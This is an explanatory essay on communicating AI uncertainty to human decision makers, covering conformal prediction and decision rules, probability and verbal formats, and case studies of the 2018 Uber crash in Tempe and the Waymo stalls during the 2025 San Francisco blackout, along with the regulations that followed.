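An operator who reads "person or boxes" still has to choose an action. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, derive a rule for someone who wants a guarantee such as "in at least 90% of cases, the result will be at least this good". Let u(a, y) be the value of action a when the truth is y, and ν(x) the level guaranteed in case x. The decision maker wants to

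maximize E[ν(x)], subject to P( u(a(x), y) ≥ ν(x) ) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the share of cases in which the guarantee may fail, here 10%. Suppose that all this person has is a set C(x) that contains the truth with a probability of at least 1 − α. The rule is then to look up each action's worst result within the set and choose the action whose worst result is best:

a(x) = argmaxₐ min over y in C(x) of u(a, y)

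Kiyani and colleagues prove that this max-min rule is the best way to use the set under the least favorable probabilities compatible with the set's coverage. The proof requires α to be below 50%.

They also prove that a well-designed set contains everything this decision maker needs. Someone who knew all the probabilities could not obtain a better guarantee. The idea of the proof is as follows:

1. Take the best policy that anyone could find with full knowledge of the probabilities, along with the levels it guarantees.
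2. For each case, list every possible truth under which the policy's action reaches the guaranteed level.
3. The real truth is on this list whenever the guarantee holds, which is at least 90% of the time. The list is therefore a valid prediction set.
4. The action's worst result on the list is no lower than the guaranteed level, so the max-min rule guarantees at least as much as the original policy.

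It can't guarantee more on average, because applying the max-min rule to any valid set gives a policy with a valid guarantee, and step 1 started from the best such policy.

The list in this proof keeps the labels for which the intended action works well enough, so unlike an ordinary conformal set, it depends on how good or bad each outcome would be. If the robot's helper became busier, the list could change even if the picture stayed the same. Kiyani and colleagues give a method for building such lists from calibration examples, but the participants in the two trials above saw ordinary conformal sets.

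The guarantee also doesn't limit how bad the remaining 10% of cases can be. Suppose every shape has a 5% chance of being a person. Sending the robot forward causes no loss in 95% of cases, which satisfies a 90% guarantee. The best list would therefore contain only "boxes", and the rule would send the robot forward, where it would hit a person in one case out of 20. The rule is cautious only if the designer sets α below the probability of the accident.

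### When the average matters

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) are more skeptical. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, they argue that the best way to use a prediction set is undefined for someone who wants the best average result, because the set doesn't show how likely each of its members is.

In a version of this problem with three options, the delivery robot's operator can wave the robot on, make it wait, or send it across the road. Crossing costs 0.7 in lost time whatever the shape is, and the other costs are the same as before.

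| Option | Cost if it is a person | Cost if it is boxes | Worst case in the set | Average cost at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave it on | 99 | 0 | 99 | 39.6 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Cross the road | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

An operator who applies the max-min rule to the set "person or boxes" should cross. With the probabilities, the operator should wait, because over 100 such calls the total loss would be about 60 from waiting and 70 from crossing. But waiting would lead to a loss of 1 on about 60 of those calls, so an operator who must never lose more than 0.7 on any call should still cross.

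With a stricter coverage target, the same two labels could also appear when the chance of a person is only 20%. Crossing would then have the lower average loss too, at 0.70 against 0.80 for waiting. An operator who sees only the labels can't tell these situations apart.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Kiyani and colleagues themselves write that calibrated probabilities are the right format for people who maximize the average outcome. The choice between probabilities and prediction sets therefore depends partly on the goal. A company that handles thousands of similar calls a day has good reason to care about the average, whereas a rescue coordinator with one drone and one battery may prefer a guarantee.

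Hullman and colleagues also point out that people have information the model lacks. Suppose the operator knows that a school beside the van has just let out for the day, and that this triples the odds of a person. A 40% chance means odds of 2 to 3, which become 6 to 3, or 67%. The operator can't do this calculation with the set, because it doesn't include probabilities. At a 10% chance, the set would also omit "person", although the news about the school would raise the chance to 25%.

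A rescue coordinator may want to tell the robot which locations are likely before it starts searching. *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication* (Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt, 2025) compared three ways for people to tell a robot where an object might be. Ranking the likely places was faster and easier than entering exact probabilities. Painting a heat map on the floor plan was the least accurate, though a case study suggested that the lower accuracy wouldn't necessarily harm the robot's search.

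Hullman and colleagues warn that people can also misread the coverage figure as the chance that the set contains the right answer in the case before them. Even specialist writing can encourage this mistake. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that a set of two diseases at a 95% confidence level means the patient has one of them with 95% probability. The chance in a particular case can be far lower, as the earlier example of pictures taken at dusk showed.

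How much a prediction set helps depends on whether its user can check the labels in it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models one user who recognizes the right label whenever it is in the set, and another who picks from the set at random. With two labels and 90% coverage, the first would be right 90% of the time and the second 45%. An operator who can move the robot for a better view is closer to the first. Even for this operator, extra labels take time to rule out, and conformal methods can add many. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, the sets reliably contained the true class of a cell sample but often included unlikely classes too.

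### Counting dots

Frequency displays turn a probability into things people can count. They are particularly useful for quantities, such as how long a search drone will take to reach a valley. A quantile dot plot might show 20 dots along a time axis, each standing for a 5% chance. If 17 dots are left of the 30-minute mark, the coordinator can see that the drone has an 85% chance of arriving within half an hour. A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one possible result. In the robot's case, some frames would show a person stepping out from behind the van and others would not.

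According to *Evaluating judgment of spatial correlation in visual displays of scalar field distributions* (2025), both designs help people reason about probabilities more intuitively. Fernandes and colleagues (2018), cited in *VizTA* (2025), found that quantile dot plots or cumulative probability curves improved people's decisions about public transport.

However, reading a display correctly does not guarantee a good decision. *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025) notes that many evaluations have tested how well people perceive probabilities rather than what they do with them. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which showing a model's confidence as a frequency helped people adjust their trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. The coordinator who reads 85% correctly still has to decide whether a 15% chance of arriving late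 justifies sending a second drone.

### What "likely" is worth

Words are quick to say over a radio, but people disagree about what they mean. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) tested five phrases from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports. The IPCC's guidelines define "about as likely as not" as 33% to 66%, so an operator would hear the same phrase for the 40% chance of a person and the 60% chance of boxes.

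In one experiment, 200 people drew lottery tickets that could win £2. Some saw the chance of winning as a number and others as a phrase, and each person named the lowest price they would accept for the ticket. The 149 people who saw phrases later stated what percentage each phrase meant to them. They took "likely" to mean 69% on average, but individual answers ranged from 25% to 100%. For "exceptionally unlikely", which stood for 1%, the average answer was 10% and the highest was 95%.

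This spread would cause problems for the operator of the robot on the pavement. Given the robot's costs, if it can only go on or wait, the operator should let it go on only when the chance that a person is there is below 1%. An operator who takes "exceptionally unlikely" to mean 10% would make the robot wait every time.

Even people who understood a phrase correctly sometimes responded to it differently than to a number. Bodenberger and Thommes compared people who saw "75%" with people who saw "likely" and took it to mean 75% to 80%. The second group priced their tickets about 23 pence lower, after adjustment for differences such as age and numeracy. "About as likely as not" lowered prices by 14 pence compared with "50%", while the other three phrases made no clear difference. The result for "likely" comes from only 61 readers and has a standard error of 10 pence, so the true effect could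 be much smaller. Bodenberger and Thommes attribute the lower prices to a dislike of ambiguity, since people who interpret a phrase correctly can't be sure that they have. An operator might likewise hesitate more after "the way is likely clear" than after "75% clear", although the robot's evidence is the same.

Hedged wording can also make people doubt good and bad advice alike. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which an AI system's hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept its answers, but no more accurate.

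### More detail without better judgment

Some recent experiments with language models have tested whether people judge advice better when they are shown more detail about its uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marked on individual words or word fragments, on the relations between parts of an answer, and on the whole answer. Marks on words or fragments made people agree with the system more often without helping them detect its errors. Marks on relations led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the marks instead of checking. A remote operator might similarly stop looking at the camera picture once the software has shaded the doubtful regions.

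Explaining a system's uncertainty may add little to stating it. In an experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI system stated high certainty than when it stated low certainty. Their confidence did not differ significantly between seeing an explanation of the uncertainty, an explanation of the verdict or no explanation. An explanation could still have improved their decisions, which confidence ratings don't measure.

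### Choosing a format

A calibrated percentage for every outcome that matters, including unlikely but dangerous ones, is probably the best choice for an operator who repeatedly decides whether a robot should go on, wait or take another route. The operator can weigh these percentages against the consequences and adjust them for local knowledge. The closest evidence from robotics is the building-search game of Wang and colleagues, in which a confidence percentage helped people work with a faulty robot. If the percentages are badly calibrated, they can be worse than no help, and a conformal set is safer as long as its coverage holds.

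A short set suits a specialist who can check each possibility. A clinician can order another test, for example, and an engineer can inspect two suspected parts. Showing probabilities next to the set would let the specialist decide what to check first. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* describes a prototype for lung cancer care that displays probabilities and sets. It recommends reading a set that contains both "will respond" and "will not respond" as a sign that the patient needs closer monitoring or more tests, not a change of treatment.

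Someone who needs a guaranteed minimum result should have a prediction set designed around the losses, and follow the max-min rule with a small enough α. Dots work well for arrival times, distances and other quantities, particularly when the person must compare them with a deadline. Words should accompany a number rather than replace it, because they describe the source of the doubt better than its size. For the shape behind the van, the operator's screen could read: "Person 40%, boxes 60%. The van hides the lower half. Move forward for a better view?"

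## Two failures on the road: Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2025

A message about uncertainty helps only if somebody receives it in time to act. In Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test car warned its operator only 0.2 seconds before it hit a pedestrian. In San Francisco, driverless taxis sent requests for human help during a power cut, but so many requests came in at once that some taxis blocked the street while they waited.

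### Tempe: a label that kept changing

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV that Uber had turned into a self-driving test car was approaching at about 44 miles per hour, with an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the car's recorded data to reconstruct what its software did.

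The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was still about 110 meters away. The software then kept changing its label for her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
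| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving; partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of traveling along that lane, but it gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored all the earlier positions, and with them the evidence that the woman was moving. When a label lasted long enough for the software to detect movement again, the assigned goal was to travel along the road, although she was walking across it.

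In Tempe, the software never labeled Elaine Herzberg a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the software's design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. More driving would not have fixed this. Uber's test cars had already covered that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that jaywalkers were a routine sight.

The changing labels in the table show that the software was unsure what it had detected, but path prediction used only one label at a time. McAllister and colleagues had warned about this loss of uncertainty between components a year earlier. The published table contains no probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the perception software had computed any. Even without probabilities, the software could have predicted the danger by keeping the woman's earlier positions, because something was crossing the road whether it was a vehicle, a bicycle or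 a person.

### A one-second pause against false alarms

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 meters per second cubed.

The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over. The car did not alert the operator when the pause began.

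After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would make the collision less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

Like the thresholds for stopping and asking, the pause implies a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake would be. Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, though the NTSB does not say that needless braking was to blame. A pause is much easier to justify if an attentive person is ready to act during it. In Tempe, the operator spent five of the last six seconds before the crash looking down toward where she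 had put her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency among the contributing factors.

The car's recorded speeds suggest that the discarded positions did more harm than the pause. When the pause began, the car was about 22 meters from the woman and would have needed about 27 meters to stop, even if its brakes had reached the permitted maximum instantly. The car was about 50 meters away when the software first labeled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact. A correct prediction at that moment would have been early enough, because the car could have stopped in about 42 meters without exceeding either of Uber's limits.

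Braking during the pause could still have reduced the harm. If the car had immediately braked as hard as it was permitted to, it would have hit the woman at less than 20 miles per hour. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, which would have kept the speed above 30 miles per hour, so removing the pause alone would have achieved little.

Uber also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its emergency braking on. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

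After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It also removed the pause and let braking build up four times as fast. In Uber's simulation, the new version recognized the woman as a pedestrian when she was 88 meters away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Because Uber changed several things together, the result doesn't show which change would have been enough on its own. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, down from 45.

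### What the log ruled out

The car had recorded its speed, each label, the sensor that produced it, the predicted path, and the actions the software planned and carried out. Without these records, investigators might have accepted two plausible but false explanations.

The evidence is against the first explanation, that it was too dark to detect the woman in time. She becomes visible in the video from the car's forward cameras only about two seconds before the impact, but the log shows that the radar had detected her 3.6 seconds earlier. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour also found that people could see much farther than the video suggests.

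In the last few seconds before the crash, the car slowed from 44.7 to 40.5 miles per hour. The log of planned actions shows that it was slowing for a right turn at the next intersection. A record of speed and braking alone would have made it look as if the software had begun to respond to the pedestrian.

The log shows that the predicted path changed with the label, but to explain the decision, investigators also needed to know the rule that discarded the earlier positions, and Uber had to tell them why it had introduced the pause. With the log and the rules together, the NTSB's account covers the source of the uncertainty, the thresholds, and what would have changed the outcome, but not the fourth item that an explanation needs, the estimate itself.

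### San Francisco: 7,000 dark signals

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited a long time for an answer and added to the congestion.

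The best source for the other figures is Waymo's January 30 filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services (Waymo, 2026). Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. The first signals failed around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

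The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. The city's transportation agency calculated from this percentage that there could have been up to 64 retrievals. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, puts the number at 63 or more in a summary of a public hearing. The summary also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count stops rather than cars.

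These figures don't show how often cars failed to handle a dark signal. Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops include ones caused by ordinary traffic, the congestion and other drivers, so dividing them by the 7,000 signals, which gives 23%, does not produce a failure rate. The company has not published how many of the stops began with a request for confirmation.

### When every car asks at once

A remote team can serve a large fleet because the cars usually need help at different times. During the power cut, hundreds of cars needed help for the same reason within a few hours.

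Waymo has not disclosed how many people answer requests, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose ten employees each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 20. On a normal day, ten requests a minute arrive and each gets a prompt answer. If a power cut raises the rate to 30, the backlog grows by ten cars a minute. After 15 minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and the last will wait seven and a half minutes. The backlog eventually stops growing, because waiting cars send no new requests, but by then much of the fleet is standing still.

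For the delivery robot, for example, asking normally carries a penalty of 0.3. If each minute of waiting adds 0.1, the total passes 0.99 after about seven minutes, and from then on asking is never the best choice.

However, stopping is a poor alternative at a busy intersection, because a stopped car blocks traffic whether or not it is waiting for an answer. If the penalty for a needless stop rises from 1 to 5, the chance of a person below which going on is better than stopping rises from 1% to 4.8%, and asking can be worthwhile until its own penalty reaches about 4.8. A car therefore needs up-to-date figures for the penalties of stopping needlessly and of asking. According to Waymo, its cars waited until somebody answered.

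Testing one car at a time would not have revealed the problem. A car that asks for confirmation at one dark signal in 20 might seem suitably careful, and Ren and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measure help similarly, by counting requests per task or per decision. A fleet operator also needs to know how likely the cars are to ask at the same moment. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was young, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

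### Telling the cars about the power cut

Waymo now alerts its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can respond sooner. The company can now also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

Marking the region changes the cars' estimate of whether a signal is out, but not the burden of asking. Suppose that on an ordinary day, four out of five signals that look dark to a car really are dark, and the fifth is a working light that the camera missed. The odds of a real failure are 4 to 1. If news of a power cut makes a real failure 50 times as likely relative to a camera error, the odds become 200 to 1, a probability of about 99.5%, and the car may no longer need to ask. But if the camera misses a red light at an intersection that still has power, the same news will make the car more confident, wrongly,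 that the signal is dead.

Police directed traffic by hand at some of the dark intersections that evening, so cars that cross such intersections more decisively also have to notice officers. Waymo's cars have had trouble with this. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company issued two recalls in November 2026, one after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, on May 8 the car stopped when the officer signaled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward and hit another vehicle. If this account is right, the failure resembles the one in Tempe, because the software gave too little weight to what it had just observed. A planner that updated a belief would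 have kept a high probability that the officer was still there. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6.

The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three cars drove into a construction zone on November 5, and that the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

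Waymo had already explained similar incidents in June, in a report to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes them to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognize the construction zone, or both. Entering a zone that the car has recognized is an error in how it weighs hazards, and failing to recognize the zone is an error in perception. The report doesn't give the number of incidents with each cause. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action, so the repair was inadequate even if the explanation was true.

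The cars were too hesitant in the power cut and too willing to keep driving in the construction zones. In their statements, Waymo and the DMV do not connect the freeway incidents with the changes made after the power cut. But a company cannot fix both problems by making its cars more decisive or more cautious everywhere.

### Who received an explanation, and when

People in the street learned almost nothing while the cars were stopped. Fortune (2025) describes a passenger, Michele Riva, whose car stopped without notice in front of a crowded intersection, one minute from the destination. Waymo says that passengers can get instructions for leaving the car safely through the app, the screen in the car and a support team. A passenger deciding whether to get out would also want to know that the car was waiting for an employee's answer, and for how long.

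The emergency services had a more urgent need. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and firefighters had to move a third at the burning substation.

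The ambulance crew needed to know how soon the car would move or how to move it themselves, and no uncertainty estimate would have helped with that. The hotline and the confirmation checks both failed because they relied on Waymo's staff, whom everybody needed at once. A message on the outside of the car could have given a crew instructions without a phone call.

Waymo published its general explanation within a week, but regulators waited longer for numbers. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company would not give them in public at a conference with the commission on January 9. Waymo released them three weeks later, 41 days after the power cut. At the March 2 hearing, according to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives still declined to say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many cars the company had per remote operator.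 The commission receives detailed reports on long stops, but SFMTA says the city cannot see them because Waymo claims confidentiality.

Without those details, nobody outside the company and its regulators can reconstruct a single decision from that evening. They would need the car's estimate that the signal was dark, the rule that triggered the request, the times of the request and the answer, and the length of the queue. For Tempe, the public can follow the software's labels to a tenth of a second, but the NTSB didn't adopt its report until 20 months after the crash. In San Francisco, many people at the scene got no message, and the city is still asking for the full record. It would be sensible to send people at the scene a short message immediately and give investigators the full record later.

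### What companies must record

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically and gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with such systems, in areas such as hiring and credit. As adopted in 2024, neither provision applies directly to the driving software of type-approved cars. Article 2 exempts AI in these vehicles from most of the act, and other articles require the EU to take the act's technical requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules. Those rules are based on the General Safety Regulation of 2019, which requires automated vehicles to have event data recorders and systems that give safety information to other road users. The regulation does not give passengers or pedestrians a right to learn why a car stopped.

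The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government require companies to collect and share data. It also provides for inspectors who investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame. Regulations made under the act determine much of what a company must record.

California has more specific duties. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.8* defines a data recorder that stores the status and operation of a car's sensors for the 30 seconds before a collision. In Tempe, those 30 seconds would have covered the whole period from detection to impact, but a record of the sensors alone would not have shown the changing labels, the predicted paths or the one-second pause. The definition refers to collisions, so it doesn't cover a car that waits at a dark signal without hitting anything.

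The state adopted further rules on April 28, 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several that address what went wrong in San Francisco. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official order. The DMV can also restrict where, when and how a company operates without suspending its whole permit. According to Digital Policy Alert, the emergency provisions took effect on July 1.

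Companies must also report certain events. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the main kinds. When a test vehicle brakes hard on a faster road, the company must report what type of object the software perceived as the reason. This report comes closest to explaining a decision, but it is required only when a car brakes hard. The car in Tempe did not brake hard before the impact, so the crash would not have produced such a report, although the company would have had to report the collision. None of the reports described in the overview has to include the software's uncertainty estimate or the threshold used to turn that estimate into an action.

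For a car stuck in a traffic lane, the company must report how long it stood there, what staff tried before somebody moved it, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once. But a car counts as immobilized under the rule only if somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that waits ten minutes for a remote employee's confirmation and then drives on by itself apparently doesn't count. If the same power cut happened again, Waymo would have to report about 60 of its 1,593 long stops, and most of the waits caused by the backlog would go unreported.
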